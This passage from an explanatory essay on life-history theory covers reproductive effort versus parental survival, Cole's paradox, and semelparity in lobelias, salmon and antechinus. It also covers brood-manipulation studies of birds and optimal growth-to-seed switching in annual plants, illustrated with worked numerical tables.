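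Skipping a season makes sense by the same arithmetic. Suppose that in a year with little food, nesting would give a seabird a 2% chance of producing a future breeder but lower its own chance of survival by three percentage points. On average, nesting would add 0.02 breeders through the offspring and subtract 0.03 through the parent's risk of death, so the bird would do better to wait.

In *Reproductive effort is inversely proportional to average adult life span*, Charnov (2005) used the regular ways life histories change with body size to make Williams's prediction more exact. If adults of one species live twice as long on average as those of another, they should make half the effort each year, so total effort over an average adult life would be about the same in both species.

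Birds vary roughly as Williams expected. When Ricklefs compared nine traits in 34 bird species, a single scale from fast lives to slow ones accounted for 71 percent of the variation, and 46 percent after he allowed for body size. Species at the slow end are larger, mature later, lay fewer eggs and survive better. But this pattern can't confirm that parents limit their breeding effort to protect their own survival, because Ashmole's explanation, based on crowding and food, predicts the same correlation. Ricklefs complains that biologists came to neglect this alternative. Two major textbooks published in 1992 had only one index entry for density dependence between them.

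Williams's prediction also requires that the dangers that kill adults kill them more often than they kill the young. If a new predator halved the survival of adults and young alike, both b and s would halve at every level of effort. The population would grow more slowly or shrink, but the best effort would stay at 0.52.

Williams also predicted that effort should increase with age, because an older animal usually has fewer breeding seasons ahead of it. If the animal in the first model is certain to die after a particular season, full effort is best in that season because it has no future breeding to protect. One season earlier, the best effort is about 0.59, because the animal could breed only once more and its survival is worth less than a young animal's. Two seasons before the last, the best effort is about 0.54. Most of the increase therefore comes in the last season, and real animals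 seldom have a fixed last season. An old parent may also be weaker, so it can raise fewer young even while it puts a larger share of its resources into them.

### When full effort wins

In all these examples, the parent does best by putting less than full effort into breeding, unless it is likely to die anyway. This result depends on the shapes of the two curves. Another model could keep the first model's maximum values, 1.2 offspring and a survival of 0.8, but use b = 1.2E² and s = 0.8(1 − √E).

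| Effort (E) | Surviving offspring (b) | Parent's survival (s) | Growth multiplier (λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.11 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 0 | 1.20 |

A parent that makes half the maximum effort now gets only a quarter of the offspring but loses about 70 percent of its chance of surviving. Moderate effort is the worst choice, and only types at or near full effort can maintain their numbers. The most successful of these breeds once and then dies.

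Madhav Gadgil and William Bossert showed in 1970 how the outcome depends on these shapes, and William Schaffer extended the analysis to animals of several ages in *Selection for Optimal Life Histories*. When each increase in effort brings a smaller return and harms the parent more than the last, selection favors repeated breeding and leads to the same pattern of effort across ages, whatever the starting point. When returns accelerate and the first increases in effort do most of the damage, selection usually favors breeding only once.

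Returns on effort diminish when a parent takes the easiest gains first. A bird collects nearby caterpillars before distant ones, and extra chicks compete with those already in the nest. Each increase in effort does more damage than the last if an animal can use spare fat at first but must later break down muscle or go without sleep.

Returns accelerate when a parent must make a large effort to breed at all. A fish that swims hundreds of miles to its spawning ground has made most of the effort and faced most of the danger before it lays an egg, so a little more effort then yields many more eggs. Returns could also accelerate if a large display of flowers attracted more than its share of pollinators.

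Selection does not necessarily favor full effort even when breeding has little effect on survival at most levels of effort. In *Life History Trade-Offs* (2020), a classroom exercise, offspring rise in direct proportion to effort (E), while survival is P(1 − Eᶻ), where P is the survival of an animal that does not breed. When z is high, breeding barely reduces survival until effort is near its maximum. If P is 0.5 and full effort gives 1.2 surviving offspring, full effort is best at z = 2, where survival falls sooner. At z = 20, the best effort is only about 0.89, because an animal at that level gets nearly nine-tenths of the offspring and keeps nearly nine-tenths of its survival.

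The curves can also have a mixed shape. Returns might diminish at first and then accelerate once a parent starts to break down its own body for the sake of its young:

| Effort (E) | Surviving offspring (b) | Parent's survival (s) | Growth multiplier (λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 1.35 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 1.25 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 1.40 | 0 | 1.40 |

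Full effort is best here, but a population at 0.4 would probably stay there. A variant with slightly more effort would do worse than its neighbors and die out, so only a single large change could carry the population across the dip. Schaffer suggested that historical accidents of this kind had trapped related species on different peaks. His possible example was two groups of salmon and trout, *Oncorhynchus* and *Salmo*. *Oncorhynchus* includes the Pacific salmon that die after spawning, while *Salmo* includes the Atlantic salmon, some of which survive to spawn again.

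### Cole's paradox

LaMont Cole, who coined the word "semelparity", raised the puzzle of why any organism breeds more than once. He compared an annual plant, which sets seed once and dies, with a perennial that sets seed every year forever. He concluded that the gain from becoming perennial was "exactly equivalent to adding one individual to the average litter size" (quoted in Hughes 2017, *Between semelparity and iteroparity*).

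Repeated breeding is generally more common than breeding once, but a simple calculation suggests that nearly all plants should be annuals. If an immortal perennial produces ten young a year, there are eleven plants the next year, counting the parent. An annual that produces eleven young also leaves eleven plants. Both types multiply elevenfold a year, so one extra seed is worth as much as immortality and sounds much easier to achieve.

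Cole did not see this as a puzzle about the fitness of individuals. In *Population Regulation and the Life History Studies of LaMont Cole*, Blomquist (2007) explains that Cole believed selection acted largely on whole populations and would remove those that wasted energy on unnecessary young. Cole wanted to show that the value of breeding repeatedly depends on the age at which an organism matures. For example, an organism that breeds once, at age three, needs about 16.5 young to match one that starts at the same age and produces ten a year forever, because the extra young now take three years to start breeding. Blomquist adds that the paradox became famous only in the early 1970s, when other biologists seemed to have solved it.

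The best-known solution comes from Charnov and Schaffer (1973), in *Life history consequences of natural selection*. Cole's comparison assumed that every seed grows into an adult. Let j be the chance that a young plant survives to breed, and s the chance that an adult survives from one year to the next. If the annual produces B young and the perennial produces b a year, their growth multipliers are:

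Annual: λ = jB

Perennial: λ = jb + s

Setting these equal and dividing by j gives B = b + s/j, so the annual must produce s/j more young than the perennial to match it. Teaching notes from Brown University give the same condition, that the annual's advantage in seeds must exceed the ratio of adult to juvenile survival. In Cole's case both survival rates were 1, so the ratio was 1.

Few real plants come close to that. If adult survival is 0.8 and juvenile survival is 0.05, an annual needs 16 more young a year than a perennial to grow at the same rate. A perennial with ten young a year has a λ of 10 × 0.05 + 0.8, or 1.3, and an annual needs 26 young to match it. An annual with the 11 young that Cole's rule requires would have a λ of 0.55, so its numbers would fall by almost half each year.

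Gleeson's *Fitness, Reproductive Value, and Cole's Result* (1987) interprets both Cole's original result and its correction in terms of reproductive value. A parent with an 80 percent chance of surviving is worth 0.8 of an adult next year. A newborn is worth only 0.05, so it takes 16 newborns to equal the parent's value. Under Cole's rule, one was enough because the rule assumed that a newborn was as likely to survive as its parent.

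The extra young are harder to produce when the perennial has few to begin with. In a population of steady size, the perennial produces four young a year, since 4 × 0.05 + 0.8 = 1. The annual needs 20 to match it, five times as many. If the population is doubling each year, the perennial produces 24 and the annual needs 40, only 1.67 times as many. Fast growth therefore favors breeding once, because offspring born in later years then count for less.

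In *To Age, to Die*, Zeineddine and Jansen (2009) proposed another possible advantage of breeding only once. In their model, populations that do so evolve faster and therefore keep up better with a changing environment. This might help explain why breeding once persists, but it does not change how many extra young an annual needs.

### Lobelias, yuccas and agaves

Two species of giant lobelia on Mount Kenya provide an unusually direct test of this reasoning. Both grow as rosettes of leaves for an estimated 40 to 60 years before they flower. *Lobelia telekii* lives on dry slopes, puts everything into one flower spike that can be more than three meters tall, and dies. *Lobelia keniensis* lives in wetter ground and has several rosettes. Each rosette dies after flowering, but the rest of the plant lives on and flowers again.

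Young (1990), in *Evolution of semelparity in Mount Kenya lobelias*, calculated how much more seed a plant would need to produce to gain by flowering only once. If p is the chance of surviving from one flowering to the next, a plant will flower an average of 1 + p + p² + … = 1/(1 − p) times. In a population of steady size, a single fatal flowering must therefore produce 1/(1 − p) times as much seed as an ordinary one. Young followed marked *Lobelia keniensis* plants for up to eight years to measure how often they died and flowered.

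| Site | Yearly adult survival | Years between flowerings | Increase in seed needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wetter | 0.988 | 7 to 8 | 13-fold |
| Drier | 0.984 | 14 | 5-fold |
| Very dry | 0.972 | 16 | under 3-fold |

Adults rarely die in any one year, even at the driest site. But they flower there only about once every 16 years, and the small yearly risks add up to a 36 percent chance of dying between flowerings.

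Young then compared the two species near the boundary between their habitats. *Lobelia telekii* produced three to four times as much seed as its relative did in a single flowering, and its flower spike was four to five times as heavy. Young concluded that a plant could gain three- to fivefold by flowering once. That gain is far too small to favor flowering once at the wetter site, about break-even at the drier one, and probably large enough at the very dry one, which lies within the normal habitat of *Lobelia telekii*. The match is impressive, although the figure for the driest site depends on three deaths among 30 plants in three and a half years.

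The increase seems similar in other plants. Young collected estimates for short-lived species such as wild rice, lupines and sunflowers. In most of them, plants that breed once put about 1.5 to 5 times as much into a single reproduction as close relatives that breed repeatedly, though a few estimates were higher.

The lobelias also show how hard it is to measure the shape of a curve in nature. In *Lobelia telekii*, flower spikes twice as large produced four times as much seed, but this is not clear evidence of accelerating returns, because the tallest spikes grew in the wettest places, where plants had more resources to begin with. Differences in individual quality also complicate comparisons of natural clutches. Young had shown earlier that extra pollinator visits did not increase the number of seeds, which ruled out the most obvious reason a tall spike would be more efficient.

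In the 1970s, Schaffer and Valentine Schaffer studied the same question in agaves and yuccas, desert plants of the Americas. Many agaves grow for years or decades, send up one huge flower stalk and die. The researchers found that, among species that flower once, pollinators preferred taller stalks, and a larger share of the flowers on those stalks set fruit. Relatives that flower repeatedly showed neither pattern. Competition for pollinators seemed to have pushed some species into ever larger displays until no resources remained for survival.

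Later experiments by other researchers undermined this explanation. In one yucca and one agave that flower once, a shortage of resources usually limited the number of fruits, and a shortage of pollinators rarely if ever did. Young notes that pollinators might still matter if taller stalks father more seeds on other plants or if pollinators run short in rare years. Low odds of surviving to flower again could also explain why agaves flower once, as they seem to for the lobelias, but Young had not tested the model on desert plants.

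### Salmon and antechinus

Pacific salmon face both conditions that favor a single breeding effort. A sockeye salmon spends years at sea before it returns to the stream where it hatched. It stops feeding on the way and uses its own body to fuel the journey and produce eggs or sperm. The journey takes much the same effort whether the fish will lay many eggs or few, so returns accelerate. A survivor would have to get back to the sea, recover, and make the journey again, so its chance of a second spawning would be low even if it put less effort into the first.

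Suppose a restrained female has a one in ten chance of spawning again, and one female egg in a thousand grows into a spawning adult. By Charnov and Schaffer's formula, her survival is worth 0.1/0.001, or 100 female eggs. If she could lay 1,000 female eggs by using up her whole body, selection would favor holding back only if she still laid more than 900. The figures are invented, but the example shows why a fish can gain by killing itself for a modest increase in eggs, while a perennial plant would need to produce several times as many seeds to gain by dying.

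Antechinuses are small, insect-eating marsupials from Australia. Nearly all males die within a few weeks of their first mating season, before they are a year old. They mate for hours at a time while high levels of stress hormones break down their immune systems. Females often live long enough to wean their young, and some survive to breed in a second year.

Diana Fisher and colleagues argued in 2013 that competition among sperm drives the males to this extreme. Females all mate within the same short period, timed so that they wean their young when insects are plentiful, and each mates with several males. A male that mates for longer fathers a larger share of the young, and one that saves its strength has few chances to use it later in the year. This effort need not produce more young in total, because males are mostly competing over who fathers them, but a male that held back would lose its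 share to the others.

Many organisms fall between those that breed once and the birds that nest every year. Hughes argues that biologists should treat breeding once and breeding repeatedly as the ends of a continuous scale, based on how concentrated an organism's reproduction is in time. More than half of the 59 orders of flowering plants in Hughes's survey contain species of both kinds, so lineages have evidently switched many times. Individuals can also differ within a species, as in certain yuccas and lobelias, which may breed once or several times depending on the plant and its circumstances.

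## Do parents really pay for breeding with their survival?

Models of parental effort assume that a parent that works harder now is less likely to live to breed again, but the wild birds that raise the largest broods usually don't die soonest. Winder, Simons and Burke (2025), in *No evidence for a trade-off between reproduction and survival in a meta-analysis*, pooled studies of 30 bird species and found that birds that naturally laid more eggs than others of their species were more likely to be alive a year later.

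### How extra food hides a trade-off

People with large houses often have expensive cars as well, even though money spent on a house can't be spent on a car, because some people have more money than others. In 1986, Arie van Noordwijk and Gerdien de Jong applied the same reasoning to animals. In their model, each animal acquires an amount of resources, A, devotes a share of it, B, to reproduction, and uses the rest for its own survival.

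Suppose that each unit of food a bird puts into breeding yields one egg, and each unit it keeps adds ten percentage points to its chance of surviving the year. Three birds all put 60 percent of their food into breeding:

| Territory | Food | Eggs | Chance of surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 5 | 3 | 20% |
| Average | 10 | 6 | 40% |
| Rich | 15 | 9 | 60% |

An observer would see a positive correlation between eggs and survival, with survival almost seven percentage points higher for each extra egg. The trade-off still exists, because if any of these birds laid one more egg from the same food, its survival would fall by ten points.

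If all three birds instead had ten units of food and put 50, 60 and 70 percent into breeding, they would lay five, six and seven eggs and survive at rates of 50, 40 and 30 percent. Now the trade-off is plain. Real animals differ both in what they acquire and in how they divide it. If the two vary independently, the covariance between breeding and survival (positive when they rise together, negative when one rises as the other falls) is

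V_A · b(1 − b) − V_B · (a² + V_A)

Here a and b are the averages of the amount and the share, and V_A and V_B are the variances. The first term comes from differences in resources and the second from differences in how animals divide them. If the standard deviation of food is 20 percent of its average and birds put 60 percent of their food into breeding on average, the trade-off shows up only if the standard deviation of that share is more than about ten percentage points.

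Natural selection may even produce a positive correlation between clutch size and survival. In *The Cost of Reproduction in Birds* (1988), Nur modeled females that differ in condition and each lay the number of eggs that gives them the most offspring over their lives. Females in the best condition lay the largest clutches and still survive best, because they leave the most offspring by putting only part of their advantage into eggs. The result held for several shapes of the fecundity and survival curves. If birds adjust their clutches to their own condition, the theory therefore predicts a positive correlation, so finding one can't count as evidence against the idea that breeding lowers survival.

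Winder and colleagues also mention the possibility that birds already close to death lay fewer eggs. Poor health would then cause both the small clutch and the early death.

### Making parents work harder

Experiments avoid these problems by assigning brood sizes regardless of the parents' condition. Researchers move chicks between nests, as they do to test Lack's principle, but follow the parents instead of the young.

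The first results were mixed. Nur gave blue tits broods of 3, 6, 9, 12 or 15 chicks, and females with three chicks returned more than twice as often as females with fifteen. But brood size did not affect the return of females in one of the three years, or of males in any year. In a Canadian study of tree swallows, 67 percent of females with two extra chicks returned, against 58 percent of those with ordinary broods. Results for great tits in Wytham Wood were contradictory. Females with four extra chicks survived less often than females with four fewer (40 against 63 percent), but those with three extra survived slightly more often than those with three fewer.

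Small samples explain some of this confusion. Nur calculated that if 44 percent of one group survives and 40 percent of another, even 1,000 birds in each group would be too few to show a difference at the usual level of statistical significance. In Nur's model of a tit, a difference of that size lowers the best brood size from eleven chicks to nine. So a drop in survival could be large enough to matter in evolution and still go undetected in almost every field study.

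The clearest single-year result comes from kestrels, small falcons that breed across Europe. Cor Dijkstra, Serge Daan and colleagues published the first findings in 1990, and a chapter by Deerenberg, Daan and Dijkstra in *Parental energy and fitness costs in birds* (Deerenberg 1996) gives fuller ones. The researchers studied 200 pairs in the Netherlands, moving two chicks, about a week old, from some nests to others with similar laying dates and clutch sizes.

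| Brood | Young fledged | Parent's daily energy use (kJ) | Parents seen alive a year or more later | Died within a year, among parents found dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two fewer | 2.95 | 368 | 61% | 22% of 18 |
| Unchanged | 4.61 | 428 | 50% | 33% of 30 |
| Two extra | 6.35 | 449 | 46% | 60% of 15 |

The last column addresses a weakness of most such studies. A parent that fails to return may have moved away, and a hard season might encourage it to move. The kestrel researchers therefore also used public reports of ringed birds found freshly dead. Sixty percent of the parents with enlarged broods had died by the end of the first winter, compared with 29 percent of the other two groups combined. Birds from all three groups were found at similar distances from the study area.

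The extra deaths came between November and March, months after the young had fledged, so predators catching busy parents can't account for them. Deerenberg suggests that the work may have weakened the birds' immune systems, so that they died when the weather worsened. Mortality nearly tripled between the smallest and the largest broods, while daily energy use rose by only 22 percent. But only 15 of the dead birds had raised enlarged broods, so the true effect could be much smaller.

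In other species, raising more young reduces parents' later reproduction rather than their survival. In 1988 Lars Gustafsson and William Sutherland reported an experiment on collared flycatchers on the Swedish island of Gotland. Parents given extra chicks survived about as well as others, but they laid smaller clutches in later years.

### The same treatment every year

Most experiments enlarge one brood and check whether the parent is alive a year later. Boonekamp, Salomons and colleagues (2014) instead enlarged or reduced the broods of wild jackdaws near Groningen, giving each bird the same treatment every year it bred. In *Reproductive effort accelerates actuarial senescence in wild birds*, they report that mortality rose with age three times as fast in birds with enlarged broods as in birds with reduced ones. The lives of birds with enlarged broods were 34 percent shorter on average,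 according to the University of Groningen's *Large family shortens lives of jackdaw parents*.

The difference shrank when the sample grew from 186 birds to 320. In Boonekamp, Bauch and Verhulst (2020), *Experimentally increased brood size accelerates actuarial senescence and increases subsequent reproductive effort*, mortality rose 1.56 times as steeply with age in the enlarged group, and remaining life expectancy was 3.8 years, compared with 4.7 in the other group. In the first year, 69 percent of parents survived in both groups, so a one-year experiment would have found no difference in survival. According to the fitted curves, a bird's risk of dying is nearly equal in the two groups at the start and about 50 percent higher in the enlarged group after five years.

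The 2014 jackdaw study can't show how the harm to parents builds up. Winder and colleagues point out that no group had an enlarged brood in only one year, so damage that accumulates is hard to tell apart from separate harm each year. No group kept its normal brood size either, so extra chicks may have shortened the parents' lives, or having fewer chicks may have lengthened them.

The longer-lived parents did not produce more young, either. Enlarged broods still had 2.9 chicks on average at 30 days old, against 1.5 in reduced broods, which comes to roughly 11 chicks against 7 over the parents' remaining lives. However, the chicks from large broods were in worse shape. Their telomeres, the protective ends of the chromosomes, shortened faster, which in this population predicted a lower chance of reaching adulthood.

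The 2020 study also gives some support to Williams's idea that an animal with less life ahead of it should work harder at breeding. In the years after their first enlarged brood, parents laid larger eggs relative to the other group, and a growing share of their chicks survived. Boonekamp and colleagues conclude that these birds were working harder, though they inferred this from the eggs and chicks, not from measuring effort directly.

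### A small average cost

Experiments on different species give such different results that a statistical summary is useful. Winder and colleagues combined 78 estimates from 46 papers. Experiments that changed brood size provided 58 of the estimates, and records of natural clutches provided the other 20, where possible from the same species as the experiments or close relatives. For each estimate, they calculated how a parent's odds of survival (the chance of surviving divided by the chance of dying) changed with the number of eggs or chicks.

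Here is what their averages would mean for a parent that has a 50 percent chance of surviving the year with an average brood:

| Brood compared with the species average | Survival, if researchers changed the brood | Survival, if the bird laid that number naturally |
|---|---|---|
| One more | 48.7% | 51.9% |
| Twice as many | 43% | 60% |

The two columns show opposite trends, as van Noordwijk and de Jong's model predicts, and the difference between them is statistically clear whether brood size is measured in chicks or as a proportion of the normal brood. The experimental drop in parental survival is less certain. It is statistically distinguishable from zero only on the proportional measure, which gives a plausible range of 38 to 49 percent survival for parents with a doubled brood. The proportional measure makes more sense, because a second chick may double the work of a seabird that normally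 raises one, while a twelfth chick adds little to the work of a tit. Each added chick did indeed reduce parental survival most in species with small clutches.

The paper's title therefore claims more than its results support. McKinnon, Lagisz and colleagues (2026), in *Trade‐offs in avian parental care*, cite the same analysis as strong evidence that enlarging a brood lowers adult survival. An earlier meta-analysis by Eduardo Santos and Shinichi Nakagawa (2012) found that enlarged broods lowered survival only in males. Winder and colleagues had more studies to draw on and found no difference between the sexes.

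Their main claim is that the loss of survival, though real, is too small to explain why birds lay so few eggs. A bird with a 50 percent chance of surviving each year breeds for two seasons on average, so with six chicks a year it raises twelve. If it raised seven a year and its survival fell to 48.7 percent, it would breed for 1.95 seasons and raise 13.6. The seventh chick would cancel that gain only if it lowered the parent's survival to about 42 percent, a drop more than six times as large as the measured one.

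Winder and colleagues projected lifetime offspring for hypothetical populations with clutches of two to ten eggs and yearly survival of 20 to 70 percent, in which parents raised one to five extra chicks every year of their lives. When the extra chicks reduced the parents' survival by the average amount, larger broods usually produced more lifetime offspring, but the gain was small for combinations of clutch size and survival found in real species. Even when the reduction was five times the average, short-lived species with small clutches still did better with more chicks.

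The result is sensitive to the estimated survival loss, though. Winder and colleagues report that tripling this loss, to roughly the limit of its plausible range, reduced fitness in almost all cases. In the simple example above, tripling it would only cut the gain from 14 percent to about 9 percent, so the details of the projection seem to matter too.

The projections also assume that chicks do equally well in broods of any size. If the seventh chick made every chick in the brood, including itself, 12 percent less likely to join the breeding population, the bird in the example would gain nothing. Reviewers raised this objection to an earlier version of the paper, Winder's *The optimal clutch size revisited*. Winder replied that effects on chicks differ too much between species to include, since some parents let the smallest chick die while in other species stunted chicks catch up later. That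 is a fair reason to test only the effect of breeding on parents' survival, but a poor basis for the paper's suggestion that birds produce too few young, because poor growth and low survival among chicks are the main reasons to expect a limit on brood size.

A small reduction in a parent's survival can still lower the best brood size if chicks compete. In the earlier example that combined Lack's principle with the parent's survival, a loss of one percentage point per chick left the best brood at seven, while a loss of three points reduced it to six. For a parent with a 40 percent chance of surviving, the average loss found by Winder and colleagues is about 1.2 points per chick, and the upper end of the plausible range is about 3.3. The field evidence doesn't yet show which case is closer to the truth.

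### Within a species and between species

Comparisons between species suggest a much stronger trade-off, since bird species that lay large clutches generally die younger. *Understanding immune function as a pace of life trait requires environmental context* notes that unequal resources hide the trade-off less in these comparisons, because averaging over many individuals evens out differences in territory and health.

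Winder and colleagues propose that the same small cost explains both patterns. Within a species, laying one egg more or fewer barely affects a bird's fitness, so clutch sizes can vary widely. The cost becomes important only when reproduction exceeds the species' normal range and reaches levels typical of other species. In their projections, selection is strong only on combinations of clutch size and survival that real birds don't show, and it pushes species with those combinations back toward the usual range.

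The simple calculation only partly supports this. A bird with 20 percent yearly survival and two chicks would gain 48 percent from a third, while a bird with 70 percent survival and ten chicks would gain 6 percent from an eleventh. But most of that difference comes from one chick being a larger addition to two than to ten, and very little comes from the parent's survival. Ashmole's explanation of the pattern between species, based on crowding and food, also remains possible.

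A flat curve within species is also weak evidence that breeding barely reduces parents' survival, because fitness changes little near the best level of effort even when the reduction is large, as in the earlier model. One reviewer made the related point that a model with a strong trade-off could produce the same figure as the projections. The direct estimate from the experiments is better evidence that the reduction is small, but it depends on whether the parents really worked harder.

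### How hard the parents worked

To examine whether breeding lowers parents' survival, McKinnon and colleagues collected 313 estimates from 62 studies of 31 species. Each study had changed brood size and measured how often or how much the parents fed the young.

As life-history theory predicts, parents increased care for enlarged broods by about 0.36 standard deviations and reduced it for smaller broods by about 0.47. For changes of the same relative size, parents responded about twice as strongly to losing chicks as to gaining them. This fits the idea that harm to parents rises steeply above the normal level of effort, because parents would then be reluctant to go much beyond it.

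It would also fit other explanations. Chicks often disappear from nests in nature, but extra ones never arrive partway through a breeding attempt, so parents may have no evolved response to a sudden increase. A missing chick can also mean that a predator has found the nest, so a parent might stay away out of caution even if the remaining chicks still need food.

The theory did much worse at predicting which species would respond most. By Williams's reasoning, long-lived birds should be less willing to work harder for an enlarged brood. But adult survival and clutch size explained almost none of the differences in response. The number of broods per year and total lifetime productivity explained slightly more, but a model that included either one accounted for less than 5 percent of the variation. The relative size of the change to the brood accounted for 18 percent.

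This result gives the theory only weak support, but the test was also weak. Almost half of the estimates came from three species, and 57 of the 62 studies came from Europe or North America. The longest-lived birds in the sample lay only one or two eggs, so adding a chick roughly doubles their brood.

The survival experiments may also understate how much fully feeding a larger brood would reduce parents' survival, because many of them may have increased the parents' effort less than the number of extra chicks suggests. The kestrels with two extra chicks, for example, used only 5 percent more energy a day than kestrels with normal broods. Parents of enlarged broods visited the nest more often, but the 27 estimates of the weight of food delivered showed no clear response to changes in brood size, perhaps because parents made the extra trips by spending less time searching and accepting smaller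 prey.

Some deaths may also be missing from the data. In most of the papers, the researchers did not report what they did when a parent died during the experiment. McKinnon and colleagues suspect that many left out those nests, which would exclude the most immediate effect of breeding on survival.

### Genes for breeding and genes for survival

Biologists also compare relatives to estimate whether genes that increase reproduction tend to reduce survival. If the daughters of prolific mothers die young even when they grow up in different conditions, the same genes probably affect both traits.

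*Intraspecific Variation in Parental Care May Reflect Variation in Parental Quality* reports that Chang and colleagues combined genetic estimates in 2024 and found no overall evidence of genetic trade-offs. Survival had a positive genetic correlation with other life-history traits. This rules out the simplest defense of the theory, which is that good territories and lucky weather hide a genetic trade-off.

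Even so, unequal resources can also hide a trade-off among genes. *A shared mechanism of defense against predators and parasites* applies van Noordwijk and de Jong's condition to genotypes, which may differ in how much food they help an animal acquire. A harmful mutation that makes a bird slower at catching insects would leave it less food for both eggs and repair. If such mutations are common, the genetic correlation will be positive even though every bird still has to divide its food between the two.

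The finding weakens a common explanation for genetic variation in breeding. Biologists have often assumed that genes for high reproduction come with short lives, so that selection favors neither high nor low breeders. If some genotypes both reproduce more and live longer, selection should make them more common, and something else must keep the worse ones in the population. That could be new mutations, or conditions that favor different genotypes in different years or places. Winder and colleagues also cite work on guppies and killifish that found no trade-off between reproduction and survival.

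### Where else the cost could fall

A parent that survives raising a large brood may still breed less well later, an effect that a study measuring only parental survival would miss. Rooks that had raised enlarged broods in a Norwegian experiment fledged fewer young the next year, mainly because fewer of their eggs hatched. In another experiment, great tits took longer to replace a lost brood if the first had been large, and the replacement brood did worse. In the year after a large brood, Nur's blue tits laid as many eggs as before, but fewer of their young survived.

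These costs may add up. Winder and colleagues acknowledge that the few studies that measured several of them together found that only their combined effect favored the most common brood size. This finding is the strongest reply to the claim that birds underproduce, but the studies cover very few species.

The cost may also rise faster at higher levels of effort. Winder and colleagues fitted a straight line to each study, which gives a sensible average but would understate the harm from the largest broods if the cost does rise this way. They considered fitting curves but decided the data were too sparse to do so reliably.

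### What the theory loses if the cost is small

Lack's principle does not need a cost to the parent at all, and Williams's rule holds whether the cost is large or small.

But the theory then explains much less about why individuals and species differ. If an extra chick barely affects a parent's survival, a small clutch is poor evidence that the parent is limiting its effort so it can breed again next year, and a long life gives it little extra reason to do so. The rule that longer-lived species should make proportionally less effort each year then needs evidence other than brood experiments.

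The experiments do little to weaken the case against all-out effort. They typically add a few chicks to a normal brood, and no researcher has driven a songbird to its maximum effort on one nest. A drop in parental survival of one or two percentage points per added chick near the normal brood size is compatible with near-certain death at maximum effort, as in salmon and male antechinuses.

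## Why spend on growth and repair before offspring?

The birds in the brood experiments were full grown, so food they did not give to their chicks could help them only by keeping them alive and in good condition. A young plant or animal can also use food to build a larger body, which will collect more food later. Growth delays reproduction but makes more of it possible. The benefit of growth is easiest to see in annual plants, because they complete their lives in one season.

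### When an annual plant should flower

Cohen (1971), in *Maximizing final yield when growth is limited*, worked out how a plant should divide its production between its own body and its seeds. New leaves, stems and roots help the plant produce more, while seeds add nothing to production but are the only part that survives the winter.

Suppose that each gram of plant produces 0.1 grams of new material a day and the season lasts 100 days. A plant that only grows will multiply its size by e^(0.1t) in t days. If it then puts everything into seed, it stays the same size and makes seed at a constant rate until the season ends. Starting from a size of 1, its total seed is

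0.1 × e^(0.1t) × (100 − t)

| Day of the switch | Size at the switch | Total seed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 50 | 148 | 742 |
| 80 | 2,981 | 5,962 |
| 90 | 8,103 | 8,103 |
| 95 | 13,360 | 6,680 |
| 100 | 22,026 | 0 |

The plant that produces the most seed spends the first 90 days of its 100-day life growing, then switches to making seed. Its seed totals about 8,100 times its starting size, compared with only ten times for a plant that makes seed from the first day. On day 90, one more day of growth would raise daily seed output by about 10 percent but use up one of the ten days left for making seed. In a longer season, the plant should spend all the extra time growing, so in a 200-day season it would switch on day 190.

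The plant gains nothing by making a little seed while it is still growing. On day 80, a gram of new leaf can still produce two grams of seed by the end of the season, so it is worth more than a gram of seed. On day 95, it can produce only half a gram. The comparison is the same for every gram the plant makes that day, so all of them should go to leaf or all to seed. Theorists call this all-or-nothing pattern "bang-bang" control.

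Cohen's formula also covers plants that move material from their leaves into their seeds before dying, which makes leaves grown late in the season more valuable. If leaves make up half the plant's weight and the plant can recover 40 percent of the leaves' weight, the best day to switch from growth to seeds in this example moves from day 90 to day 92.

### Plants that may die early

Now suppose plants die at a rate of 0.05 a day, but any seed they have already made survives. A gram of new leaf is still worth making if the plant will live, on average, for more than ten of the days left in the season. At this death rate, that average falls to ten when 13.9 days of the season remain, so the switch moves to about day 86.

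Only about 1.3 percent of the plants that grow first live long enough to make seed. Even counting those that die, their average yield is 74 times the starting size, compared with twice the starting size for plants that make seed from the start, because growth of 10 percent a day more than makes up for a death rate of 5 percent a day. But if the death rate is 10 percent a day or more, a plant can never expect to live more than another ten days, so it should put everything into seed from the start.

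The effect depends on seeds surviving the plant's early death. If the plant lost its unripe seeds too, the same death rate would reduce the yield of every schedule by the same proportion, and day 90 would still be best.

*Optimal allocation of energy to growth and reproduction* (1986) gives a more general rule that also covers animals that breed many times. An organism should keep growing as long as the extra production from one more unit of size, multiplied by its adult life expectancy, exceeds one. A short season or a high death rate therefore leads to early maturity and a small adult.

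### Diminishing returns to size

No plant can grow by 10 percent a day for long. Its leaves begin to shade one another, it needs more stem to hold them up, and its neighbors compete for the same water and nutrients. Lindh, Johansson and colleagues (2015), in *Constrained growth flips the direction of optimal phenological responses among annual plants*, added such limits to the model. They proved that the best switch from growth to reproduction is still abrupt if the death rate is constant, but the limits can change its date a great deal.

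Suppose production per gram starts at 0.1 a day and falls steadily as the plant grows, reaching zero at 1,000 times the starting size. The best day to switch from growth to reproduction is now about day 63, and the yield is about 845 times the starting size. Waiting until day 90 would yield only 98 times the starting size, because a plant close to its maximum size uses nearly all its energy to maintain itself.

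When size limits growth, better growing conditions can make plants flower earlier instead of later. If production doubles to 0.2, the plant with no limit on its size should flower on day 95 instead of day 90, because it has more to gain from each extra day of growth. The plant with a limit reaches a useful size much sooner and should flower on about day 34 instead of day 63. Lindh and colleagues found this reversal in two standard models of limited growth. So biologists who know that a warmer climate has made plants more productive still need to know how size limits growth to tell whether the plants should flower earlier or later.

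### Growing and breeding at the same time

Many organisms do not switch from growth to reproduction all at once. Fish, reptiles, clams and perennial plants often keep growing after they begin to breed (Ejsmond 2015, *Seasonality in offspring value*).

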